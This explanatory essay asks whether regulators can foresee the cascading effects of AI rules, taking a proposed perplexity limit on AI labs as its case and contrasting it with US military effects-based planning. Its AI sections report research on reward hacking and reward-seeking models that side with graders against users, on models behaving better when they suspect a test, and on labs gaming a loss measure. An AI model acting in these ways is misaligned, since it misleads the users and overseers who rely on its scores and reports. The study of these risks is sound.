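# Can regulators foresee the cascading effects of AI policy?

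## What a cascading effect is and how an AI policy causes one

A cascading effect is an indirect consequence of a policy, caused by how the people or systems it affects react. If a city caps rents, the direct result is that tenants pay less. If landlords then sell their flats instead of letting them, leaving fewer to rent, that is a cascading effect. Rules for artificial intelligence (AI) can also have cascading effects, because the companies that build the strongest systems are few, well informed and quick to change how they work. A proposal from late 2026 is a good first case because a senior scientist at one of the companies it would bind has publicly described how he expects the industry to react.

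### A limit on perplexity

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and the president of OpenAI, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the leading AI laboratories agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would change over time and could loosen as safety methods improve. A lab could pass each one only after showing that it had sufficient safeguards. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the shared measure. As Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say what the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that did not.

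Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Write $p_i$ for the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Over a text of $N$ tokens, the loss and the perplexity are

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

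A model that gave every actual next token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Labs measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score.

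*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for the yardstick. It argued that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a good predictor on a great deal of data. If that is right, a single number taken early in training would predict much of what the finished model will be able to do.

### The chain that Anthropic's chief scientist foresaw

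Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the rival lab Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised Pachocki for publishing OpenAI's figures, published Anthropic's own, and named three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

One problem with a limit on pretraining loss is that loss does not measure the capability that reinforcement learning adds. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The measure would have this flaw even if no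 lab changed its behaviour.

Kaplan's other two drawbacks concern how labs would respond to a limit, which is where the cascade begins. A lab close to the line could make its loss look worse without making its model worse. The most detailed news account of the essay, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives several of Kaplan's examples: the lab could change how the size of the training steps shrinks at the end of the run, add a second training objective, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers do not pay for low loss, so these tricks would cost the lab almost nothing. But to look weak on a capability index, a lab would have to ship a worse product or lie. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity, because the formula takes the logarithm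 of zero, but it could still be arbitrarily capable.

Kaplan worries most that labs will respond to a limit on pretraining by shifting to RL. He argues that they will take smaller, cheaper pretrained models and put them through much heavier RL, perhaps even slipping ordinary text prediction into the RL stage. Labs can already improve models without better pretraining. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a pretraining loss of 0.279, but their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5 with no such limit in place.

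Kaplan's evidence on whether that would be less safe comes from four Claude models that entered post-training (everything after pretraining) in the same batch. Anthropic ran an automated audit on them in which a lower score means less misbehaviour. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, which had the strongest pretraining, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, and a model that suspects a test may behave better. The comparison also suggests how stronger pretraining affects behaviour, not how extra RL affects a model with weaker pretraining.

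A possible third link is what heavier RL would teach the models. Kaplan says Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments, which are automated tasks with scoring rules, and that where a rule has a flaw, intense optimisation amplifies misbehaviour and the habit of chasing the score. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues propose a theoretical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They predict that more varied training, at a fixed amount of computation, favours strategies that work across many environments, and chasing the score is one such strategy.

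The link between that prediction and Kaplan's chain is this reference's inference, and it depends on two further assumptions. The first is that labs under a limit would train on more varied tasks, not just train longer on the tasks they already have. The second is that the prediction holds when the amount of computation changes, since a lab that could no longer improve its models through pretraining would presumably use more computation for RL.

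The experimental evidence is also mixed. In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the more RL a model had undergone, the more it sided with its grader against its users or developers. For a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL, and found no such effect. One project on one model does not overturn the July result, but it is a good reason to call the third link no more than possible.

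### Order, feedback, delay and adaptive actors

Planners call the direct result of an act its first-order effect, the result of that result its second-order effect, and so on. Here the act is the limit, and its first-order effect is that labs keep their pretraining loss above it. The second-order effect is that labs move into RL, and a third-order effect would be models that chase reward. Cascading effects start at the second order, where people begin to do things that the rule did not require.

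A prediction about a chain of effects becomes less certain with each added link. Suppose a planner gives each of three links an 80% chance of holding, provided the previous one held. The chance that the whole chain holds is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

Feedback occurs when an effect alters its own cause. Pachocki wants the limit to hold until researchers reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If heavy RL made models harder to monitor, researchers would take longer to reach the milestone, the limit would stay in force longer, and labs would rely on RL for longer. This loop would amplify the labs' original reaction, but feedback can also dampen a reaction. Kaplan recommends tracking the capability of finished models alongside loss, and if labs adopted a limit on both,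 a lab would gain much less by moving its effort into RL.

Delay is the time between a cause and its visible effect. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives a reason to expect a long delay at the third link. It distinguishes reward-hacking, where a model earns a high score through actions its designers did not intend, from reward-seeking, where a model reasons about what will score well and acts on that. A reward-seeking model that expects the grader to catch a faked test result will do the work properly. Its behavior looks fine until it meets a task where it expects cheating to score better, which may be months after the training decisions that led it to cheat.

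An adaptive actor is a person or organisation that changes its conduct in response to a rule. AI labs, their competitors abroad and the governments that host them are all adaptive actors. Altman and Brockman anticipated one such reaction when they asked for shared limits, arguing that cautious labs would otherwise fall behind the rest. They wrote that OpenAI's pause in training its strongest models that September had come "at a real competitive cost".

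How far anyone can trace a chain of effects depends on the kind of system it runs through. In a closed system, the analyst knows the parts and the links, and the parts do not change their aims in response. For example, an engineer who knows the capacity of every line in a power grid can calculate which lines will overload when one fails, and can rely on that answer later. A complex adaptive system, such as the AI industry, consists of actors who watch, learn and change their behaviour, so the same act can draw a different response each time. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, good enough to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he expects it to mislead once it is used to decide what a lab may build. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people turn it into a target.

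### Four things one may try to foresee

A forecaster can try to predict whether a cascading effect of some kind will occur, its direction, its size, and its date. Some of these are much harder to predict than others, and a forecaster who is right about one may have nothing useful to say about another.

Regulators can be very confident that labs would react somehow to a binding limit. They would be wrong mainly if the limit never bound, which Downes (2026) suspects in *People must remain in control of the future*, reading the proposal as a fancy way to have no limits at all. Pachocki makes a similarly general forecast about AI itself. He expects new transformative capabilities once log-perplexity (the same quantity as the loss) enters a range of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". An unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732 in November.

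Kaplan's forecast that effort would flow into RL is strong because the incentive is visible and labs have already taken that route. The direction of the effect on safety is harder to foresee and is in dispute. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for human or automated monitors to read. A limit on how far loss can fall would slow that trend. Kaplan accepts the finding but replies that the monitors can improve along with the models, and he judges unrestrained RL the greater danger. Two chief scientists with access to excellent private data disagree about whether the same limit would, on balance, make AI safer.

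There is one real estimate of how much a cap on perplexity would slow AI progress. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models (anyone can download their parameters) released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a linear model that predicts each one's ECI score from its release date and the log-perplexity of its pretrained base. At fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the open-weight frontier as a whole (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the figure carried over to the leading labs, a cap could at most about halve the speed of progress. Ivanov has good reason to be unsure that it would. The data come from a period when labs could improve their models both by lowering perplexity and by other means, and under a cap they would put all their effort into the other means.

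Nobody has offered a date. Without a first limit there is no starting point to count from, and the curves would be a poor guide to timing anyway. 机器之心 reports an analysis by METR, an independent evaluator, which found that OpenAI's loss had fallen roughly four to ten times faster since early 2026, while the capability index had not sped up to match. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so it spreads the same uncertainty over more tokens and gets a lower perplexity per token. Unless the labs corrected for this, the same perplexity limit would stop Anthropic well before OpenAI.

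### Compute thresholds and impact assessments

Governments already regulate AI through a similar proxy, the compute threshold, which applies a rule to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set it at 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. On the day of Kaplan's essay, his colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier forward, took less computation than that. This makes the threshold a weaker proxy, but it is not yet evidence of a cascading effect, because Kaplan credits better algorithms, which every lab wants with or without a law. It would be a cascading effect if labs had limited their training runs to stay under the threshold.

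An impact assessment is an estimate of a rule's costs, benefits and side effects that officials write before adopting the rule. The European Commission and US federal agencies write them for major measures. Each one commits the government to a written forecast that others can later compare with what happened. A proposal between companies doesn't go through this stage. Kaplan's essay did part of the same work, but he helps run one of the firms the limit would bind. He knows better than any official how a lab would respond, and he has a stake in the answer.

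### The competing views

Soldiers, modellers and policy scholars disagree about how much of a chain of effects a planner can predict. Advocates of effects-based operations, an approach to military planning, held that planners can start from the change they want in an enemy's system and reason backwards to the actions that will cause it. The commander of US Joint Forces Command rejected that approach in 2008, arguing that war is too unpredictable for it. Practitioners of system dynamics, who simulate a system's feedback loops and delays on a computer, hold that these simulations can show in advance how the system will counteract a policy. Advocates of adaptive policy want rules to include monitoring and a set procedure for revision, so that less depends on the first forecast. Advocates of reversible policy prefer rules that a government can easily withdraw. Those who worry most about permanent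 harm answer that regulators sometimes have to act before anyone can forecast well.

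## The case for planning from effects

Effects-based operations (EBO) grew out of the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. Two US Air Force officers did the most to shape the idea. Colonel John Warden ran Checkmate, a planning cell in the Pentagon, and Lieutenant Colonel David Deptula, who had worked for him, became the main planner of the air attacks. Both argued that a planner should decide what the enemy's system must stop doing, then look for the least force needed to achieve that. The war tested this approach unusually well, because they could often see within a day whether the enemy had reacted as they expected.

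### The enemy as a system

Warden thought officers had become so absorbed in fighting that they forgot its purpose. The Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz had described destroying the enemy's forces as a means to a further end. In *Strategy and Airpower*, Warden (2011) complained that planners gave that end only "lip service".

Warden modelled an enemy country as five rings to keep the intended outcome in view. Riggins (1995), in *Out of the Web and Into the Revolution*, lists them as leadership, organic essentials (such as electricity and oil, which the country cannot run without), infrastructure, population and armed forces in the field. Readers have interpreted the model differently. Fadok, comparing Warden with the strategist John Boyd, describes a theory of striking from the inside out, with the leadership as the central target. But Warden's own essay in the collection *Airpower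 Reborn* starts from the future the planner wants and works out which parts of the enemy's system to attack together to reach it. On that reading, the rings help a planner see how targets affect one another rather than ranking them.

Deptula's *Effects-Based Operations* (2001) also treats a state as a system made of smaller systems, and it distinguishes controlling a system from destroying it. A commander would have to bomb every radar, missile battery and command post in an air-defence network to destroy it, but can control it just by stopping it from working, for example by cutting off its electricity. This takes much less force and frees aircraft for other targets. An enemy under this kind of control can still act, as Iraq did when it put single aircraft into the air, but those aircraft made almost no difference without a working air-defence system behind them.

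The other half of the theory was to attack every important system at once. Deptula calls this parallel attack, after the wiring of light bulbs. In a series circuit, current has to pass through each bulb to reach the next, and air forces had traditionally fought the same way. They bombed radars to reach command centres, command centres to reach airfields, and so on until they could reach the targets they had wanted from the start. In the Second World War, the campaign against Germany's ball-bearing and aircraft factories took seven months and the campaign against its oil took six. While the bombers concentrated on one industry, the others had time to recover. The plan for the first 24 hours of the Gulf War listed 152 separate targets, more than the US Eighth Air Force hit in 1942 and 1943 together.

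Speed also made prediction easier. A model of an enemy goes out of date once the enemy starts to adapt. Deptula argued that the coalition hit Iraq's systems too fast for the Iraqis to repair them or find substitutes. For a while, a thinking opponent had no time to adapt and so behaved rather like a closed system.

All of this depended on new technology. In 1943, half of a B-17's bombs landed more than 3,300 feet from the aim point, while half of the laser-guided bombs used in 1991 landed within about 10 feet. The F-117, a stealth aircraft that radar could barely detect, also did not need many escorts. In the opening hours of the war, one conventional raid used 41 aircraft, including three drones, to attack three aim points. At about the same time, 20 F-117s attacked 38 aim points. Deptula gives the planning method much of the credit, but nobody could have planned this way with B-17s, so it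 is hard to say how much it deserves.

### The air-defence plan

Deptula's best example is the attack on Iraq's air defence command system. In August 1990 intelligence officers told the planners that two sector operations centres ran the whole network, one in Baghdad and one at Tallil air base in the south. Each had two bunkers under 37 feet of concrete, dirt and rock. Weapons experts worked out that destroying both bunkers at one centre would take eight F-117s with two bombs each, with each bomb digging deeper into the hole left by the last. The planners had 16 F-117s, so attacking both centres would use all of them.

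Deptula tells the rest of the story in *Planning and Executing the Desert Storm Air Campaign*, a 2021 keynote speech. On 30 August 1990 he flew to Bahrain to brief the naval commander, but on the way out a fire behind the instrument panel forced his plane back. While he waited for another plane, he read a detailed intelligence report on the Iraqi network. The network had four sector centres, not two, and each had three to five interceptor operations centres that could take over if the sector centre failed.

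The first plan would therefore have failed even if every bomb had hit. Two sector centres and a dozen or more interceptor centres would have gone on working. By the old arithmetic, four sector centres alone needed 32 F-117s, twice as many as the planners had.

The next day, in the planning room in Riyadh, Deptula imagined a 2,000-pound bomb going off at the other end of the building. He and his colleagues would probably survive, but they would leave. The Iraqi crews would leave their command centres too, and no one would be there to direct the missiles. The coalition only needed the centres to stop working while ordinary, non-stealthy aircraft flew past, and it could do that without destroying them. Using fewer bombs only made sense if nearly every one hit, so Deptula asked the commander of the F-117s how accurate they were, and learned that they had scored 34 direct hits in 35 live drops.

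By 6 September the planners had rewritten the attack. In the 2001 essay Deptula says they put no more than two F-117 loads on any sector centre, which would be up to four bombs. In the 2021 speech he remembers one bomb for each facility and two for a couple of critical ones. Both figures are far below the earlier 16.

The plan for the first 24 hours now had F-117s flying 42 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) to make 76 target attacks. The first plan had sent 16 aircraft against two targets. Deptula describes the change as 38 times as many targets for just over two and a half times as many sorties. Targets per sortie rose from 0.125 to about 1.8, or roughly fourteenfold. Some of that gain presumably came from easier targets, since the new list included chemical and biological weapons sites that may never have needed eight aircraft each. But the planners could spare aircraft for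 those sites only because they had stopped trying to destroy the bunkers.

The first-order effect of this attack was a hole in a roof. The second-order effect was that the crew left, and the third-order effect was that ordinary bombers could cross Iraq without organised resistance. John Correll writes in *The Assault on EBO* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013) that Iraq's command-and-control network no longer existed by the morning of the first day. The magazine belongs to an association that promotes air power, so he is not a neutral judge, but the plan clearly worked. Deptula correctly predicted a chain that ran through human reactions. It helped that nearly anybody would leave a building after a bomb hit it, so he did not need to know what Saddam Hussein wanted or how loyal an Iraqi officer felt.

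### Checking the outcome instead of the damage

Air forces usually judge a strike by photographing the damage. A centre that one bomb had emptied would have shown only a small hole from above, and analysts would have rated it fully operational. So Deptula had a representative of the Electronic Security Command tell him every day which air-defence centres were transmitting. He had F-117s strike those centres that night and left the silent ones alone.

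The two ways of judging a strike led to opposite conclusions about Iraq's electricity. On 15 February 1991, four weeks into the war, intelligence analysts at Central Command concluded that the campaign against the grid had missed its objective, because bombers had not destroyed or damaged all 26 sites in the target set to the required percentage. But the objective was to stop electricity production in certain areas for a time. The power was already off in Baghdad, and the grid in the rest of the country was not much better. Deptula knew this from daily reports out of Washington, where Warden had set up a cell to gather intelligence, and he had already cut strikes on the grid to maintenance levels. A planner who trusted the February report would have sent crews on dangerous flights to bomb power stations that were producing nothing.

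Some Iraqi managers switched off their own power plants so that the coalition wouldn't bomb them. In a sense they were gaming the coalition's measure, but they could only do so by doing what the planners wanted. By contrast, a lab could game the perplexity limit by making its model's loss look worse without making the model any weaker.

Deptula's measure still covered only whether electricity was flowing, not what the blackout did to hospitals and water pumps, where one would look for the cascading effects of turning off a country's power.

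### What Joint Forces Command added

In 1999 US Joint Forces Command, a headquarters that worked across all the armed services, received the job of leading the military's "transformation". It enthusiastically adopted effects-based operations (EBO) and added two techniques. Operational net assessment (ONA) was a database model of the adversary, meant to give every planner the same detailed picture. System-of-systems analysis (SoSA) broke a country down into political, military, economic, social and other systems, each made of nodes and the links between them. Staff could then look for the node whose loss would have the effect they wanted elsewhere.

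The appeal of planning from effects was foresight. DAML's *Effects Based Operations and Operational Net Assessment* (2002), a briefing slide that a Pentagon research programme put online, argues that the more commanders know about the adversary, the environment and themselves, the better they can produce the effects they want, "with less risk of unintended consequences". If that is right, planners miss cascading effects because they lack information, and can fix this by collecting more. Deptula's wait in Bahrain fits this view, since one report changed the whole plan. But the Iraqi bunkers in that report did not move, whereas a planner's knowledge of how a government will respond to pressure can become outdated as soon as the pressure starts.

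Jeffrey Hukill, a retired lieutenant colonel who had taught at the Air Force's doctrine centre, made a related criticism in Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* (2009). He wrote that ONA's promoters offered near-perfect, predictive awareness of the battlefield. He thought SoSA reduced fighting between living, adapting opponents to simple elements and formulae, and failed to distinguish systems that merely have many parts from those whose parts react to one another.

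Deptula disliked the result too, and told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the command's staff had turned a way of thinking into a checklist with dozens of steps. A former officer recalled in Armed Forces Journal's *Live on, EBO* (2009) that Joint Forces Command staff spent two weeks in 2003 training a Pacific Command headquarters in the effects-based process. That officer praised EBO for benefiting system-of-systems analysis, so not every defender thought the additions were foreign to EBO.

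### The defence after 2008

In August 2008 General James Mattis, the new head of Joint Forces Command, ordered his staff to stop using EBO and both additions. Defenders of EBO replied that he had rejected the good part along with the bad.

Two Air Force colonels, P. Mason Carpenter and William F. Andrews, argued in *Joint Force Quarterly* that the military should reform EBO and keep it, because they thought it had proved itself in 1991 and again in the 1999 air war over Serbia. In the extract in Small Wars Journal's *And the EBO beat (debate) goes on* (2008), they accuse the command of ruining a useful concept by "promising unattainable predictability" and tying it to rigid computer models. Tomislav Ruby, writing in the Army War College's journal *Parameters*, argued that no single person can kill a concept and that the reasoning behind Mattis's order showed EBO would be around for some time.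 Correll put all the blame on the command. By his account, it had added ONA and SoSA to EBO over the Air Force's objections, and Mattis then made no effort to distinguish them. Hukill agrees that the Air Force objected, but says it did so mostly in doctrine meetings and academic settings, where few outsiders would have heard.

The dates mostly support the defenders. In the 2001 essay, Deptula already warned that intelligence about an enemy is never complete and that an enemy may react in ways nobody anticipated. He concluded that even a well-planned campaign would take "a finite, but indeterminate time". Hukill's evidence is weaker. He reconstructs the original idea from official doctrine, but by his account doctrine did not explain it well until 2004, when Joint Forces Command was already teaching its own version. And Deptula's ambitions did go well beyond bunkers. He hoped planners would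 one day be able to steer an adversary without its knowledge, which would take far better foresight than he needed in 1991.

Even Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine general who had led the opposition to EBO since the 1990s, granted that Warden and Deptula were right to make targeting officers think about systems instead of single targets. Wilf Owen's complaint, which a commenter at Small Wars Journal passed on, is harder to answer. He wrote that the meaning of EBO changes whenever someone criticises it. Its supporters credit successes to EBO after the fact and blame failures on poor execution.

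The war against Serbia supports Owen's argument. Deptula counts it in the method's favour, but he admits that nobody can know exactly why President Slobodan Milošević gave in. The air-defence plan was easier to check because Deptula had said beforehand what the centres would stop doing. If they had kept transmitting, he would have known within a day that he was wrong.

### What a regulator could borrow

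A regulator can make a rule as easy to check as the air-defence plan by writing down the intended outcome, how the rule should produce it, and how to measure the outcome itself rather than related activity.

Planners who start from the outcome consider different tools. Under Air Force doctrine, as quoted in Armed Forces Journal, planners should not begin with the capabilities they have and then decide what to do with them. A regulator makes that mistake by choosing a familiar licence or reporting form before asking what it should change. Stating the outcome also forces people to ask what happens after the first success. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Improvisation Won't Do It* (2008), airmen said they believed an effects-based plan could have helped prevent the debacle that followed the 2003 invasion of Iraq, because General Tommy Franks had planned for the main combat but not for a bloody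 aftermath. Nobody can test that claim, and Deptula's clearest successes came from switching things off, which is much easier than building a new government.

The theory is the chain of reactions, written down so that other people can look for weak steps. For the air defences, it was that a bomb hits, the crew leaves, the centre stops operating and the bombers get through. For the perplexity limit, it would be roughly that labs keep their loss above the line, so their models stay weaker, so safety researchers have time to catch up, so people stay in control. Writing this out shows that Kaplan's objection applies to the second step, because the models do not stay weaker if labs turn to reinforcement learning.

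An agency can easily repeat the mistake of the analysts of 15 February when it chooses what to measure. Counting the safety reports it has received, or the audits it has ordered, is like counting damaged power stations. The equivalent of checking whether the lights are on in Baghdad would be something like having independent testers try every month to get dangerous help from the models the public is using.

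Deptula had two advantages that an AI regulator lacks. Iraq could see that an attack was coming, but it did not know the plan, which Deptula's team thought too secret to send electronically. Companies usually read the exact text of a rule months before it applies and can spend that time preparing. Deptula could also check every day whether he was getting the outcome he wanted. When a year passes without the rare catastrophe a regulator is trying to prevent, the regulator can't tell whether the rule worked or everyone was lucky. So the regulator has to measure something earlier in the chain, such as those monthly test results, and the results are only as useful as the theory that connects them to the catastrophe.

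## Why the US joint command rejected effects-based planning in 2008

Marine General James Mattis took over US Joint Forces Command in November 2007. Its staff had been building effects-based methods since late 2000, and on 14 August 2008 he told them to stop. His memorandum, *Assessment of Effects Based Operations* (U.S. Joint Forces Command, 2008), said that people had stretched effects-based operations (EBO) so far beyond their proper use that the approach now hindered joint operations, those involving more than one armed service. His main argument was more general and concerned how far anyone can predict the reactions of a thinking opponent. EBO's defenders mostly replied by arguing about who had spoiled a good idea.

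### Nine faults

Mattis's *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations*, attached to the memorandum, lists nine faults that the Army, the Marine Corps and "other observers" had found in EBO. Four concern foresight: EBO assumes more predictability than anyone can achieve, fails to anticipate how leaders and societies will react, needs more knowledge of the enemy than anyone can get, and discounts passion, imagination and willpower. The other five concern how headquarters work: EBO is over-engineered, pulls decisions up to headquarters, is run by staffs instead of commanders, fails to give subordinates clear and timely direction, and uses confusing terminology.

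The list of nine faults came from a 2007 Army doctrine memorandum and slides from a 2005 Marine Corps conference. Both services had already turned against EBO, so the list reflects one body of opinion.

Mattis gave two reasons why prediction fails. One is that every operating environment has "an infinite number of variables", so nobody can accurately predict the outcome of an action. By that argument, nobody could predict the behaviour of a power grid, which also has more variables than anyone could list. Engineers predict it well because only a few of those variables matter. His better reason is that an enemy has free will. An enemy who works out what a planner expects can do something else, and Mattis thought no amount of technology or training would get around this. He also warned against assuming that a method which worked in one theatre of war would work in another, which limits how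 much a planner can learn from past cases.

Part of the complaint about knowledge is that seeking it can do harm. Mattis wrote that EBO had given American headquarters a "counterproductive information appetite". If a plan depends on a full picture of the enemy, staff have a reason to keep collecting information before they let anyone act, and the enemy changes in the meantime. The Pentagon briefing had promised that commanders who knew more would cause fewer unintended consequences, but it left out this harm.

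The demand for a database of another country's political, economic and social systems leads to both over-engineering and centralisation. Only a large headquarters can maintain such a database, so everyone below it has to wait for the analysis. Carpenter and Andrews, the Air Force colonels who defended EBO, answered that commanders in every service centralise decisions anyway, because modern communications let them and because they fear the political consequences of a subordinate's mistake. That is probably true, but the joint command's version of EBO gave commanders another reason to centralise.

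### What Mattis kept and what he put in its place

Mattis accepted that EBO can help against well-defined closed systems such as power grids, road networks and railways, where planners can measure the effects. He credited it with making planners think harder about the outcomes they wanted and with reviving assessments of attacks that went beyond counting damage. He also approved of four related ideas that joint doctrine had kept: commanders should study a society's history, culture and politics, use mission analysis to clarify their intent, use nodal analysis (identifying the parts a system depends on) to choose targets, and check periodically whether an operation is getting closer to its objectives.

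Deptula's attack on Iraq's air defences does not fit neatly on either side of this line. It worked through people, but it relied on a reaction that nearly anyone would have had. A planner is much less able to predict a reaction that depends on what the other side wants, or on what it thinks the planner wants.

As a replacement, Mattis offered mission-type orders, an older method in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide how. In Van Riper's example, a unit has orders to seize a bridge, and its commander knows that the purpose is to stop the enemy moving south. If the enemy turns up at a nearby ford or with barges, the commander knows to block those too, even if headquarters did not foresee them.

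Mattis wanted operations to run on "commander's intent and constant feedback loops". This method still requires a forecast, since an order to hold a river to keep the enemy from going south assumes that holding it will work. But the forecast is short, and the person best placed to notice that it was wrong has permission to act on it. This helps much less when the purpose itself is mistaken, for example if the enemy never meant to go south.

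Feedback also requires measurement, which the order may have set back. In his August 2009 assessment of the Afghan war, General Stanley McChrystal asked for more troops but admitted that the international force still had to develop ways to measure the effects of its strategy. William Gregor, a social scientist at the Army's staff college, asked in *Military Planning Systems and Stability Operations* how McChrystal could then know that the current strategy was failing, or that his own would work. Gregor attributed the lack of measures to the campaign against EBO, whose developers had at least tried to separate measures of performance (whether a unit did its task well) from measures of effectiveness (whether the task changed anything).

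Gregor asks a good question, but his explanation is doubtful. The Afghan war was almost eight years old by then, and Mattis's order was one year old. The force was also under NATO command, and Mattis had explicitly left NATO's own effects-based approach alone.

### The six links of the Dardanelles plan

Mattis took some of his strongest lines from *Chaos versus Predictability* (2004), an article by two Australian officers, Brigadier Justin Kelly and Lieutenant Colonel David Kilcullen. They raised two objections to EBO. First, nobody can apply a stimulus to a country and reliably predict the response. Second, a government probably can't agree on the right stimulus. Democracies argue in public, so the enemy hears several messages at once, and some of them give it hope.

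Their best illustration is the Dardanelles campaign of 1915. The western front had frozen, and Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, proposed to knock the Ottoman Empire out of the First World War by sending battleships through the straits to its capital, Constantinople. In modern terms, he treated the Ottoman cabinet as a weak node. The plan needed six things to happen in order:

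1. The fleet silences the forts that guard the straits.
2. The battleships get through.
3. They bombard Constantinople successfully.
4. The Ottoman government loses its resolve.
5. The Balkan states change sides.
6. Austria-Hungary turns its attention back to the Balkans, which leaves Germany isolated.

Suppose that each link had an 80% chance of holding and that the links were independent. The chance that the whole chain holds is

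$$0.8^6 \approx 0.26$$

So a plan in which every step is likely to work would fail about three times in four. Even if better weapons had made the first three links certain, the three that depended on governments would have left the plan only about a 51% chance of success.

Multiplying the six probabilities to get 26% assumes that the links are independent, meaning that each is as likely to hold whatever happens to the others. This is a strong assumption, and planners usually make it without noticing. The links could share a cause. If the Ottoman state had been close to collapse, its gunners might have fought badly and its cabinet might have given in. The successes would then tend to come together, and the chain's chance of success would be higher than 26%, up to 80% if all six links always held or failed together. The links can also work against one another, as they would if an attack strong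 enough to silence the forts convinced the cabinet that it was fighting for survival. In the worst case the chain's chance of success falls to zero, because the six 20% chances of failure add up to more than 100%, so it is possible that at least one link would fail in every case.

The Dardanelles is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The naval bombardment failed, the troops who landed to take the forts failed too, and more than 20,000 Allied soldiers died. Kelly and Kilcullen attribute this to tactical and operational problems that had little to do with the effects-based part of the plan. The chain broke near its start, so nobody learned whether the cabinet would have given in when threatened by a fleet. Kelly and Kilcullen do report that the Turks became firmer allies of Germany once enemy troops had landed on their soil, which suggests that link four was weaker than Churchill thought.

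Their Vietnam example is a more direct test of political prediction. Between 1965 and 1968 the office of Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, fed battlefield data into a computer model and used the results to adjust military pressure. He intended the pressure to "send messages" to North Vietnam and other communist countries. The strategy failed mainly because North Vietnam was fighting for total victory. The Americans had assumed it would stop when its losses grew too heavy, and better data on the bombing would not have corrected that mistake.

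In Somalia in 1993, the militia leader Mohammed Farah Aideed took the American commanders' early restraint to mean that they were afraid of losing soldiers in a city, and planned accordingly. People can interpret the same act differently, and a planner has to guess all of the interpretations that matter.

Mattis made this argument more strongly than Kelly and Kilcullen had. They wrote that a systems approach "does not guarantee" that planners can predict second- and third-order consequences, while Mattis called the idea that they can an illusion. The difference matters to anyone applying his conclusion elsewhere, because a forecast can be useful without a guarantee. Kelly and Kilcullen found the ideal behind EBO attractive, and thought that armies could come closest to it by using force more selectively. Mattis also credited Clausewitz with the remark that even first-order consequences are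 "highly conjectural", but the sentence is Kelly and Kilcullen's own.

Blaxland, a fellow officer, thought they had conceded too little. He replied in *Letters and Commentary* that effects-based thinking still suited operations short of war, and gave the Australian-led missions in East Timor and the Solomon Islands as examples. Commanders there studied local conditions and relied mostly on persuasion and police work. Blaxland doesn't say what the commanders predicted beforehand, so the examples show that the missions went well, but not whether anyone had foreseen how they would unfold.

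### Van Riper and Millennium Challenge 2002

Van Riper gave the fullest account of why maps of nodes and links fail for some systems. In what he calls a structurally complex system, such as an air-defence network, the links are fixed, so an attacker can find one and cut it. In an interactively complex system, such as an economy or a social group, relationships keep changing, many are invisible, and the system repairs itself around the damage. He accused Joint Forces Command of confusing the two by drawing nodes and links for politics and society as if those links were fixed.

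He also argued from the number of possibilities that nobody could compute the result. There are about $10^{128}$ possible games of chess, he wrote, and only $10^{80}$ atoms in the universe, and an economy is far less orderly than a chessboard. His conclusion is sound, but this argument for it is weak. We can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without listing every possible game. The number of possible paths rules out predicting the exact path, but it is weak evidence that the general direction is unpredictable.

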